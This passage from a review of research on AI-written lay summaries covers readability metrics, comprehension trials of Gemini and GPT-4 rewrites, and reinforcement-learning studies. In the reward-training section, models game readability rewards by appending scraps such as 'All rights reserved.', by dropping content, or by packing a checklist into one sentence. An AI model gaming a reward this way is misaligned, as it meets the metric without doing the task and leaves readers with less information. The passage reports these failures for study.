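Background explanation differs from the other losses because the source text may not have contained it. A paper written for specialists does not explain what a placebo is, so a summary can keep every fact in the paper and still be incomprehensible to lay readers.

Most of the evidence on this question is what readers say they want. Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, held workshops with 97 people in Louisville, Kentucky, most from a youth mentoring programme. Participants read GPT-4o's summaries of three environmental health papers. They wanted headings, definitions before the findings, and an explanation of what the results meant for their community.

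One prompt asked for 600 words of continuous prose at an eighth-grade level, and participants found the result too long and hard to interpret. Another asked for 300 words in bullet points at a sixth-grade level, and they found that too simplified. Because the prompts differed in length, format and reading level, the workshops cannot show which of these mattered. No one tested whether the definitions improved understanding.

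### What readers prefer and what experts put back

Readers can prefer a simplified text that has lost precision. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify expert summaries of computer science papers for non-specialists. Scientists and engineers from other fields then compared each version with the original. They found GPT-4o-mini's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments and simpler in 70, but in 42 judgments they found no difference in how natural the two versions sounded.

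Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries, using the readers' notes on what was difficult. They often restored technical terms. GPT-4o-mini had turned a "computational lexicon" into a "computer-based dictionary" and "verb subcategorization information" into details about "how verbs are used", and the editors changed both back. Their versions had a worse FKGL than GPT-4o-mini's (13.0 against 12.1).

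Whether the editors improved the summaries depends on the reader. "Computer-based dictionary" is less precise, but an outsider can picture it. Another of GPT-4o-mini's summaries serves both kinds of reader by describing a problem as "very complex and difficult" and adding the technical term, "NP-hard", in brackets. Im and Färber did not show the edited versions to the outside readers, and they give examples of lost precision but do not count the cases.

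Im and Färber report an average BLEU score of 0.949 for GPT-4o-mini's summaries compared with the originals, where 1 means identical wording. This score is also hard to believe, because GPT-4o-mini reworded nearly every sentence in two of the three examples they print. Either most of the 47 simplifications barely changed the original, or the score is wrong and the other automatic scores, including FKGL, may be unreliable too.

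### Do readability and completeness trade off?

The individual answers in one recent comparison of chatbots do not support the conclusion that a summary must lose content to become more readable, although the comparison seems to support it at first. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) put 30 questions about recovery from spinal surgery to three chatbots in March and April 2026. Three neurosurgeons rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

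| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 7.1 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 56.5 | 61.4 | 55.6 |
| Completeness (out of 4) | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.81 |
| Average length in words | 294 | 445 | 462 |

Gemini's answers were the most readable and the least complete. Length does not explain their incompleteness, since GPT-5.2's answers were much shorter but more complete.

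But across the 90 answers, completeness had no detectable relation to readability. If harder-to-read answers were more complete, FKGL and completeness would be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.07, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.27 to 0.14 if the answers count as independent. Correlations with the other two formulas were also close to zero. The surgeons often disagreed and gave most answers high marks, which could hide a weak relation but probably not a strong one.

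The pattern between models is weak evidence by comparison. With three models, the most readable one would also be the least complete a third of the time by chance. Completeness also differed by only 0.2 points on a four-point scale.

These were answers to questions, with no source text, so "complete" here means that an answer covered what a surgeon would expect. Still, more readable text does not have to be less complete. The result fits the prostate cancer study, whose experts did not rate the easier summaries less accurate.

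### Checking content with questions

A question-answering check tests directly for lost content. Someone writes questions about the source text, and a person or a program tries to answer them from the simplified version. If the simplified version doesn't contain an answer, that content has been lost.

In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested the reading comprehension of 112 native English speakers, using 60 paragraphs from news articles with three multiple-choice questions on each. Each participant read the original, a human simplification or a version by one of nine automatic systems, and could mark a question as unanswerable. The table shows some of the results.

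| Version | Words per paragraph | FKGL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 137 | 10.5 | 78.3% |
| Human simplification | 118 | 7.4 | 77.2% |
| MUSS (supervised) | 127 | 7.0 | 76.1% |
| ChatGPT | 123 | 10.5 | 74.4% |
| EditCL, aimed at grade 5 | 131 | 6.1 | 69.4% |
| Keep It Simple | 74 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

MUSS lowered the FKGL by 3.5 grades, and its readers answered questions almost as well as readers of the original. Keep It Simple lowered it by only 1.4 grades, but it cut nearly half the words, and its readers could answer only a fifth of the questions. Nobody could have predicted this difference in comprehension from FKGL, which ranks Keep It Simple ahead of ChatGPT.

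Agrawal and Carpuat stress that participants marked at least 14% of questions as unanswerable even for the best system's texts. But they also marked 12 to 14% as unanswerable for the texts written by people, including the original, which did contain the answers. The best systems therefore lost little of the content these questions tested. The questions did not cover everything in the paragraphs, and news is easier to simplify than a clinical trial.

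The check is difficult to automate. QAFactEval, a program that writes and answers its own questions, ranked the systems very differently from the human readers. When software answered questions that people had written, its ranking of the nine systems was much closer to the readers' ranking, with a correlation of 0.84, although it could not separate systems that were close together.

Questions about the source text can reveal omissions, but questions about the summary, checked against the source, can reveal only false or unsupported statements. The shortened inhaler summary would pass the second kind of check because everything in it is true. *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) warns that QAFactEval and similar measures may favour very short texts for this reason, and that a system can also score well by hardly changing the source.

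Models are not good at deciding which losses matter. Trienes and colleagues asked several models to find the information that GPT-4's simplifications had lost. GPT-4 at least partly identified 31.5% of the losses that students had found. A pipeline that split the abstract into small facts and checked whether each followed from the simplified text reached 42.9%, but it produced far more questions about lost information. Some of the shortfall reflects differences in judgment, since the students often disagreed. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

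A program that counts statements unsupported by the source as errors may also penalise helpful background information. For example, if a writer adds "A placebo has no drug in it" and the source does not define a placebo, the program may count the definition as an error.

### Testing the checks with deliberate damage

Researchers can also test a metric by damaging a text on purpose, as Tanprasert and Kauchak did with random full stops. FKGL also fails when the damage is to the content. In the inhaler example, deleting either the first or the last sentence loses important content. Deleting the last, which mentions the possible harm, raises the FKGL from 9.8 to 11.7 because that sentence is easy. Deleting the first, which describes the patients and the comparison, lowers it to 6.9 because that sentence is hard.

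APPLS, a collection of such tests for lay summaries, includes Guo's experiments in which only GPT-PPL responded to simpler wording. Besides simplifying passages, the tests delete sentences, shuffle them, swap numbers or names, and reverse the meaning of statements. No single metric detected every kind of damage, so Guo's team recommends using several together.

A metric can also pass a damage test for the wrong reason. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), scores on metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE and BLEU, fell steadily as the researchers added unrelated sentences to a summary. Several metrics meant to measure content were worse at detecting the irrelevant text. But the shared-word scores fell just as steadily in a separate test that only made the prose longer. They may have been responding to length in both tests, in which case adding a useful explanation would also lower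 them.

The opposite test changes the wording but keeps the facts, so a good measure of faithfulness should stay the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) includes paraphrased versions and versions with a less varied vocabulary. MiniCheck and UniEval gave the most stable scores. This stability is essential for lay summaries because a metric that counts ordinary words as errors will give higher scores to summaries that keep the jargon.

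A metric that works well in one study may not work in another. Of the metrics Agrawal and Carpuat tried, SARI ranked their nine systems most like the readers did. But in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), SARI was among the worst at matching human judgments of simplicity and accuracy, even with four human-written versions of every sentence for comparison. Writers can rephrase, explain or omit parts of a biomedical abstract in many acceptable ways, and four versions cannot cover them all.

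## Do readers understand machine-written lay summaries?

Machine-written lay summaries sometimes help readers understand, depending on what they would have read instead. People answer more questions correctly after reading a language model's rewrite of a difficult medical text than after reading the original. It is much less certain that they understand a model's lay summary as well as a human one. Many studies that seem to settle the matter measured perceived ease, by asking readers how clear the text felt or how well they thought they had understood it, and did not test comprehension with questions about the content.

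### How Google tuned its simplifier

The strongest evidence that simplifying text with a model can help readers comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used several versions of Gemini to build a system that makes a text easier to understand while keeping all of its content.

One version of Gemini rewrote 123 short texts, which averaged 62 words, and two other versions graded the results. One grader scored each text's readability from 1 to 10, and the researchers tuned it on 129 pairs of texts that people had rated. They did not use Flesch-Kincaid because changes in its scores had matched people's judgments poorly.

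The fidelity grader split the original into single claims, looked for each one in the rewrite and listed any claims that the rewrite had added. Each error carried a penalty:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Claim missing | 2 |
| Nuance lost | 2 |
| Detail lost | 1 |
| False claim added | 4 |
| Off-topic claim added | 1 |
| Claim distorted | 1, 3 or 4, depending on severity |

A prompt's score was its average readability minus a tenth of its average penalty. Another Gemini model then revised the prompt to improve the score. After 824 rounds, the scores had stopped rising. The researchers chose one of the best prompts and added four worked examples.

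Unlike a readability formula, this score falls when content is left out, but each missing claim lowers it by only 0.2. One extra point of readability therefore offsets five missing claims, which could be most of a 62-word text. The researchers set the penalties by their own judgment.

The rewrites that Guidroz and colleagues print explain more than they delete. One passage about a lung disease grows from 90 words in four sentences to 115 words in seven, because the rewrite explains terms such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis". The rewrite also mistakenly changes "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it.

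### The Gemini trial

The trial used 31 new excerpts from six subject areas. The researchers wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions about each original before seeing the rewrites. They recruited adults with no background in the subject they would read about, and roughly matched the group to the age profile of the US population.

Each participant read all the excerpts in one subject area. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. Half could look back at the text while answering, which made six arms. The paper reports 4,563 participants, but its tables add up to 4,813, and only the larger number fits its total of 49,582 answers.

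Among people who could look back, 44.3% of answers were correct with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified texts. The gain varied widely by subject:

| Texts | Change in correct answers (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +3.9 | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | +14.6 | 8.7 to 20.6 |
| Finance | +5.5 | |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 | |
| Law | +3.5 | |
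| Biology and literature, averaged | About −2 (calculated) | |

The last row is inferred from the others. The six areas had similar numbers of participants, so an overall gain of only 3.9 implies that accuracy in biology and literature fell slightly on average. A drop that small could easily be due to chance.

PubMed supplied about 60% of the overall gain. Without it, the average gain would have been a little under two points, probably too small to distinguish from zero. This is good news for lay summaries, since most of them describe biomedical papers. But the PubMed result comes from only five excerpts and ten questions. Accuracy rose by 38, 28 and 28 points on the three questions that improved most, which together account for nearly two thirds of the PubMed gain. The interval reflects variation between participants but not between texts, so five other excerpts could give quite a different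 figure.

People who could not look back at the text scored up to about nine points lower, but those who read the simplified texts still scored about four points higher than those who read the originals. Simplification therefore did more than help people find the answer on the page.

Participants also felt more confident with the simplified texts (by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2) and found the task easier (by 0.33). Guidroz and colleagues list biology and literature among the subjects where confidence rose significantly, although accuracy in those two apparently did not rise at all. They conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

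This is the only study here that combines random assignment on this scale with a comprehension test written by people who had not seen the model's text. Several limits affect how far its result applies to lay summaries. The participants were paid survey-takers with no personal reason to read about lung disease, and some probably rushed. The excerpts were short because participants in a pilot had searched long texts for the answers instead of reading them through. The system rewrote passages in full instead of summarising papers, and nobody read a human-written lay version. Google was also testing its own model.

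### Discharge summaries

Hospital discharge summaries are written mainly for other doctors, so patients who read them have much to gain from a translation. *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both comprehension and perceived understanding, using four summaries for heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a complication of diabetes. Each participant read two summaries in the original and two in GPT-4's plain-language version.

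GPT-4's versions raised scores on four multiple-choice questions by 1.2 points, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a news site written by doctors. If the maximum score was four, that is a gain of 30 percentage points, twice the PubMed gain in the Gemini trial. Ratings of understanding and confidence also rose. The benefit was greatest for Black and Hispanic participants and for people who reported little health knowledge.

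The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the prompts that produced the most readable translations. Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. The study therefore lost many of the people who seemed likely to benefit most, although the comparison stayed balanced because everyone who finished had read both kinds of text.

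Two similar experiments support the result. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults recruited online had a median comprehension score of 4 if they read GPT-4's letter and 2 if they read the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even, which is not random but is unlikely to be related to how well they read. Since students who knew much of the vocabulary also did better with GPT-4's letter, it may have been better organised as well as plainer.

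*AI patient letters improve discharge understanding* describes another experiment in which GPT-4's letters helped, but readers still missed important information about preventing complications and managing their illness.

### Studies that measured only perceived ease

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether something new is worse than the existing option by more than a set margin, here one point on a ten-point scale. ChatGPT-4o wrote lay summaries from the abstracts of 18 recent Cochrane reviews, following a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. Thirteen assessors judged these summaries and the 18 published ones without knowing who had written which.

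| Median rating (1 to 10) | ChatGPT-4o | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| How well it informed the reader | 9 | 8 |
| Ease of reading | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail | 9 | 8 |

ChatGPT-4o's summaries were therefore non-inferior on all three ratings, and were rated higher. Assessors would have submitted 64% of them for publication, compared with 36% of the human-written ones. But nobody answered questions about what the reviews had found, so the trial cannot show that readers understood ChatGPT-4o's summaries as well as the published ones.

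The choice of judges is another weakness. Two laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated each summary. The 11 laypeople came from the researchers' personal networks and social media, and the two editors co-wrote the paper, so about half the ratings came from people running the trial. The blinding seems to have worked, since assessors correctly identified only 20% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. But the researchers had adjusted the prompt after showing test outputs to two of the assessors, which may have fitted it to their tastes. They also treated repeated ratings by the same people as independent, which exaggerates the statistical significance.

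The two editors also checked each summary against Cochrane's guidance and found that 64% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries described the limits of the evidence well enough, compared with 36% of the human ones. This is some evidence that a detailed prompt can help models keep content they often omit. However, the researchers acknowledge that the human authors may not have followed the same guidance. The median Flesch Reading Ease score was 43 for both sets of summaries, so the features that formula counts explain little of the two-point difference in how easy the summaries felt.

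Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, also measured only how readers felt. They ran two randomised experiments in Korea, one with 500 people with insomnia symptoms and one with 500 smokers. Half of each group read the manufacturer's explanation of a digital therapeutic, a software product that treats a health condition. The other half read GPT-4o's simplified version, which three psychiatrists had checked for accuracy.

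Participants rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading. In the insomnia experiment, the average rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. In the smoking experiment, it rose from 1.30 to 1.55 with the simplified text and from 1.32 to 1.35 with the original. The differences are statistically clear, and participants also rated the simplified text easier and clearer than the original. But even with the simplified text, average understanding stayed below 2, the middle of the scale.

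GPT-4o's wording may not fully explain the results, because its versions also had bold key terms and clearer paragraphs, while the originals appeared as plain text. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of wording and formatting, and that feeling informed may differ from understanding.

Much of the evidence on radiology reports has the same limitation. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reviews 28 studies of simplified reports and finds higher clarity ratings and greater patient confidence, both of which measure perceived ease.

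Replacing the readers with a model would not solve the problem. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models playing patients with 99 real people. All four models overestimated how easily people could find information. On several factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost certain to say it had found the information, while most people said that the summary did not give it clearly or that they did not know.

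### How much the reader already knows

The level of simplification that gives the best reading experience depends partly on the reader. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, using summaries at three levels of difficulty. The researchers recorded how easy and interesting people found each summary, how confident people felt about understanding it and which sections they opened. The researchers did not test comprehension.

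In the first experiment, a science writer produced one version for high-school students and one for college-educated adults. A third version, the hardest, used sentences from the paper itself. People who had never heard of the topic rated the simplest version 1.5 points easier than the hardest on a five-point scale and felt 1.2 points more confident. People who knew the topic well rated all three about the same. Ratings of GPT-3's summaries followed a similar pattern in the second experiment.

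The simplest versions were also the least complete. By the researchers' count, the writer's simplest version kept 48% of the information in the hardest version, and GPT-3's kept 42%. For the third experiment, August and colleagues had GPT-3.5 simplify one sentence at a time and told it to explain details instead of removing them. The resulting versions kept 98% of the information but averaged 1,005 words, compared with 483 for the hardest version. The advantage in ease shrank to 0.4 of a point for people new to the topic, and there was no significant gain for readers who knew more.

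August and colleagues also warn that knowledgeable readers skip parts of very simple summaries, most often the section on the study's limitations, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, only readers who said they had written research papers on the topic skipped significantly more. People made that claim for 54 of the 573 summaries they read, compared with none of 597 in the first experiment and 5 of 609 in the third. All three experiments required a good approval record on Mechanical Turk, but the first and third also required the site's "master" status. More participants in the second experiment also admitted to cheating, so many of its self-described researchers were probably careless respondents. In the third experiment, the extra skipping was in the middle version, not the simplest one.

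### Why did Guo and colleagues find lower comprehension?

Guo and colleagues found that people answered questions less accurately after reading a model's text, but there was no such drop in the Gemini and discharge studies. The table compares the eight main studies, only five of which tested comprehension.

| Study | Compared the model's text with | Tested comprehension | Perceived ease or understanding |
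|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | Original excerpts | Higher | Higher |
| Kumar and colleagues | Original discharge summaries | Higher | Higher |
| Chan and colleagues | Human lay summaries (Cochrane) | Higher, after a chatbot conversation | Higher |
| Markowitz | Authors' statements in PNAS | No significant difference on questions | Higher |
| Guo and colleagues | Human lay summaries (CELLS) | Lower on questions | About the same |
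| Ágústsdóttir and colleagues | Human lay summaries (Cochrane) | Not tested | Higher |
| Seo and colleagues | Manufacturers' explanations | Not tested | Higher |
| August and colleagues | Sentences from the paper | Not tested | Higher for people new to the topic |

The choice of comparison text could explain much of the difference between these results. Guidroz and Kumar compared the model's text with originals written for specialists, while Guo and colleagues compared it with human lay summaries. All three results could be right if people understand the original least, the model's version better and the human summary best. Agrawal and Carpuat tested all three kinds of text, but they used news articles, which were already fairly easy to read.

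The baseline may not be the whole explanation, because Chan and colleagues also used human lay summaries and got the opposite result. But their 50 participants always read the human summaries first, and questioned a chatbot before reading each of the model's tailored summaries. They may have learned more from the conversation than from the summary, or they may have improved with practice. The study therefore does not show that a model's summary alone would beat a human one.

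The choice of model is a poor explanation for the differing results. GPT-4 wrote the texts that Guo's readers understood less well, and it also wrote the discharge summaries and letters that people understood better. Gemini may be better at the task, but the results differ even without the Gemini texts.

The type of task and the checks on fidelity matter more, but these studies cannot separate their effects. Google's system rewrote every sentence and lost points for each missing claim, so the answers to questions about the original usually had a good chance of staying in the text. In Guo's study, GPT-4 wrote a summary, which meant leaving some content out. Some prompts included instructions to be faithful or complete, but readers still did better with the human summaries. Asking for fidelity may not be enough without checking the output, although a full rewrite might have preserved the answers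 even without a check.

The way the questions were written could explain the whole gap. Google's researchers wrote their questions without seeing the rewrites, but Llama 3 may have written Guo's questions from the human summaries. If so, GPT-4's summaries may have lacked some of the answers. Checking whether each of GPT-4's summaries contains the answers could settle this without recruiting anyone. If most do, the advantage of the human summaries is much more convincing.

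The readers in the Guo and Google studies were more alike than the results. Both studies used paid online participants, who answered only about half the questions correctly. Three quarters of Guo's readers had at least a bachelor's degree, as did just under half of Google's. Since Kumar found larger gains among people with less health knowledge, educated readers may benefit less from simplification. That could shrink a model's advantage, but it does not readily explain why human summaries would do better.

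A trial could separate most of these explanations by randomly assigning people to read one of four versions of the same paper: the abstract, a human lay summary, a model's summary or a model's full rewrite. Somebody who had seen only the abstract would write the questions. Adding versions with and without a fidelity check would show whether the check helps. *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* used part of this design in September 2025, randomly assigning 465 adults to AI-assisted or human summaries and measuring comprehension. Its two arms test whether AI assistance makes Cochrane summaries harder to understand, but they cannot separate the effects of the task, the questions and the fidelity checks.

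## What happens when systems are trained or ranked on readability scores?

Training a model on a readability score usually improves the score, but often because the model leaves out content. When a reward favoured short sentences too strongly, models also added meaningless phrases such as "All rights reserved". Rankings are harder to distort because they usually combine readability with other measures. Even so, one entry in BioLaySumm 2025 could have risen two places just by splitting its sentences.

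### A reward for hitting a reading level

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a text, a program assigns it a number called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that earn high rewards. A readability formula is a convenient reward because it takes almost no computation and needs no human rater.

Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, trained a model to summarise news articles at whatever Flesch Reading Ease score the user requested. The reward was a bell curve centred on that target:

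reward = exp(−(score − target)² ÷ (2 × 10²))

A summary that hits the target earns a reward of 1. The reward falls to 0.61 for a miss of 10 points, 0.14 for 20 points and 0.01 for 30 points. Text that is too easy loses as much as text that is too hard, so simplifying past the target lowers the reward.

This protection has no effect while the target is out of reach. The target for the easiest text was a score of 90, meant for 11-year-olds. The model's average stayed well below that, so easier text kept receiving higher rewards. The table compares the model's summaries at that target before and after reward training.

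| Target of 90 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 67.6 | 77.8 |
| Overlap with the human summary (ROUGE-L) | 35.4 | 28.6 |
| Factual consistency (FactCC) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Readers' rating of readability | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Readers' rating of informativeness | 21.2 | 7.9 |

The last two rows come from Mechanical Turk workers, who picked from three summaries the most and least readable and the most and least informative. A system like the one used to rate chess players turned their choices into ratings that started at 25. The formula's score rose by ten points, but the workers' readability rating rose by only 1.3, which is within its margin of error. Their informativeness rating fell by 13.

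The trade-off between readability and informativeness was better at a target of 70, which was easier to reach. With that target, reward training raised the readability rating from 23.3 to 31.1, while informativeness fell from 29.0 to 21.8.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a reward based only on readability risks "degenerate solutions". They tried adding a reward for agreement with the article, but the reward-trained model's factual consistency hardly changed. They also tried steering a model that had not been trained on the reward towards the target score of 90 as it chose each word. Its summaries averaged 83.2, closer to the target than the reward-trained model's, but their factual consistency was lower still, at 0.54. Optimizing hard for the score seems to reduce factual consistency, whether or not it is done through training.

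### Rewarding common words as well as short sentences

In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) tried to simplify scientific abstracts to a high-school reading level. They started with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, after it had been trained on about 3,000 pairs of PNAS abstracts and significance statements. In early tests, with the Automated Readability Index as the only reward, the model learned shortcuts, sometimes reducing an abstract to a single sentence.

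They then replaced the formula with two separate rewards. One was for common words, measured by the logarithm of how often each word appears in English Wikipedia ("big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3). The other was for short sentences, and they gave it much less weight. They also penalized the model for straying too far from its starting point, since otherwise it might have learned to repeat one common word.

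| Text | Automated Readability Index | Words per sentence | Characters per word | Word commonness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 18.9 | 25.4 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Authors' significance statements | 18.1 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemma before reward training | 15.5 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 11.9 |
| Gemma, index as reward | 12.6 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma, two rewards, sentence weight 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
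| Gemma, two rewards, sentence weight 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 4.8 | 12.7 |

The best score, 12.5, is about six grades below the abstracts, but only three of those grades came from the rewards. Before the rewards, Gemma's text scored 2.6 grades easier than the human statements it had learned from. Its prompt asked for plain English for middle school students, so this difference is not unprompted drift.

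The model trained on the index and the best model trained on two rewards have almost the same score, but shorter sentences account for about two thirds of the first model's gain and half of the second's, by the index's formula. In a third version, with a sentence weight of 0.05, the whole gain came from shorter words, which were also the most common of the three. This version scores a grade worse than the other two. It may still be the easiest to read, given the evidence from Navy recruits that simpler words help more than shorter sentences, but Wang and colleagues did not test this with lay readers.

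Raising the sentence weight to 0.5 made training collapse after a few hundred steps, as consistently happened when the index was the reward. Before the collapse, the model learned to game the reward by ending its summaries with scraps such as "(show more)" or "All rights reserved.", which count as very short sentences but don't help the reader. Adding "All rights reserved." to a summary of five 20-word sentences cuts the average sentence length to about 17 words and lowers the FKGL by 1.1 grades.

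These scraps also appeared with lower sentence weights, and became more common as training continued. One warning sign was that word commonness suddenly began to vary more between a summary's sentences. Wang and colleagues tried penalising this variation, with little success, so they reported results from the version of each model saved just before its output became unstable. The six-grade drop therefore shows what the method can do when someone monitors the output and stops training before it becomes unstable.

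In a small check on content, three of the researchers read each model's summaries of ten abstracts and found no factual errors, but they were unsure about some omissions. For example, one abstract described zinc blocking the outward movement of part of a protein channel. In the summary, zinc "prevents the channel's parts from moving", and a non-specialist can't tell whether the missing word "outward" mattered.

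### When the reward ignores content

Later work found clearer losses. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, trained three models to answer patients' questions. The reward was highest for answers with an FKGL of 6 and no words from a list of 2,058 medical terms. It also penalized trivial answers, which was sensible because a model could otherwise avoid jargon by saying almost nothing.

Qiu and colleagues checked each answer by having GPT-4o-mini use only that text to answer a multiple-choice question. They first revised the questions until GPT-4o-mini could not answer them from its own knowledge. The more effective of their two training methods cut the average grade level by 41% and the share of medical terms by 73%, but GPT-4o-mini often answered less accurately, especially on questions that asked for facts or advice.

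In one example, a model's answer about cholesterol drugs listed several classes before training. After training, it named statins and merged the rest, including fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. The reward favored the later answer because it penalized every medical term on its list, even one that the answer explained, and did not measure accuracy. An answer that explained what a fibrate is would have scored worse than one that left fibrates out.

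This does not contradict the spinal surgery study, in which more readable answers were no less complete, because nobody had trained those chatbots on the readability scores that the study reported. Simple text can be complete, but a reward that ignores content does not penalize the model for leaving content out.

The training may also not have been needed to reach the grade. When Qiu and colleagues simply asked 25 models for an FKGL of 6, 18 averaged below 6 on advice questions.

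Other rewards can fail in different ways. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) rewarded their model with SARI, a score that compares a simplification with the source text and a human version. The model sometimes failed to stop writing, and the extra text often raised the score because more words meant more chances to match the human version. They noticed this before training and added a steep length penalty. If the human version had 20 words, a 40-word output would lose 98% of its reward. The share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost half to 5% or less.

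More recent systems include safeguards from the start. *Right at My Level* (2026) rewards easy vocabulary, coherence and preserving the meaning. *RLDE* (2026), a system that edits a document in repeated steps, bases 40% of the positive reward on Flesch Reading Ease and subtracts points for edits that change the meaning or shorten the text too much. The paper describes deleting text to improve readability as a form of cheating.

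However, its formulas compare each edit with the previous version rather than the original, so many small cuts could each go unpenalized. Ten successive cuts of 5% would remove about 40% of a document.

Rewarding a checklist of required content does not fully solve the problem either. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a model trained to write artificial scientific abstracts using a reward that checked eight details, such as the research area and the organism. One very short sentence that mentioned all eight received the full reward.

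### Training on a competition's own metrics

The most direct way to do well in a competition is to use its metrics as the reward. *Team XSZ at BioLaySumm2025* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this with nearly all of that year's metrics. The reward was the sum of two scores for factual agreement with the article, two for similarity to the human summary and one learned measure of simplicity (LENS), minus the FKGL, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau scores.

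Every metric the team reported improved. FKGL fell from 12.59 to 11.78, LENS rose from 63 to 75, and AlignScore, which estimates whether the article supports the summary, rose from 0.862 to 0.891. Training on several metrics at once therefore seems to avoid the usual trade-offs.

The comparison is unreliable because the "before" figures come from two different systems. The readability figures match the team's fine-tuned Llama 3, and the factuality figures match a separate system built on BioBART. Both systems seem to be listed near the bottom of the competition's leaderboard. The row that matches the Llama system has an AlignScore of 0.368, the worst of the 16 rows, and two identical rows that match the BioBART system have the worst Dale-Chall score. Neither system had both good results, so nobody can tell how much the reward improved either one.

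The team did not enter the reward-trained version. Even if the figures for that version are right, they show only that training on these metrics improved scores on the same metrics.

### How BioLaySumm 2025 ranked its entries

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, describe the scoring. In the main task, systems summarised articles from PLOS and eLife, and ten automatic metrics measured the results in three groups:

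- **Relevance:** ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, all of which compare the summary with the human one.
- **Readability:** FKGL, Dale-Chall, Coleman-Liau and LENS.
- **Factuality:** AlignScore and SummaC, which compare the summary with the article.

The organisers first put every metric on a scale from 0 for the worst entry to 1 for the best, a step called min-max normalisation. They averaged the metrics within each group, and then averaged the three group scores. FKGL is one of four metrics in one of the three groups, so it makes up a twelfth of the overall score.

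The FKGL scores ran from 10.52 to 16.74. A lower grade is better, so the formula is

FKGL component = 1 − (FKGL − 10.52) ÷ (16.74 − 10.52).

The team CUTN_Bio scored 10.52, which converts to 1 − 0 ÷ 6.22 = 1.00. MetinOZU scored 16.45, which converts to 1 − 5.93 ÷ 6.22 = 0.05. But MetinOZU ranks above CUTN_Bio on AlignScore, with 0.881, the best of any team, against 0.589.

Xiao and colleagues do not print the combined scores, but applying their rule to the leaderboard reproduces the order of the top ten. The last four columns below are calculated with that rule.

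| Entry | Place | FKGL | Relevance | Readability | Factuality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUWMIT | 1 | 11.74 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| MetinOZU | 5 | 16.45 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| LaySummX | 8 | 12.33 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| CUTN_Bio | 9 | 10.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

CUTN_Bio had the best FKGL, Coleman-Liau and LENS scores in the competition but finished ninth because its summaries were less like the human ones and agreed less well with the articles. The winner did fairly well on every measure. Xiao and colleagues call the winner's text "complex", although its FKGL was the third best.

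With min-max normalisation, each entry's score depends on the best and worst entries, so a team can gain or lose places because of another team's summaries. MetinOZU's SummaC score was so high (0.920, against 0.682 for the next best) that it squeezed the other entries together near the bottom of the scale. Without MetinOZU, CUTN_Bio would have finished ahead of LaySummX.

The range of scores also determines how much each grade counts. A difference of one grade changed the Dale-Chall component by 0.30 but the FKGL component by only 0.16, because the FKGL scores were more spread out. This was lucky, since Dale-Chall agrees better with readers' ratings.

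### How drift could change the order

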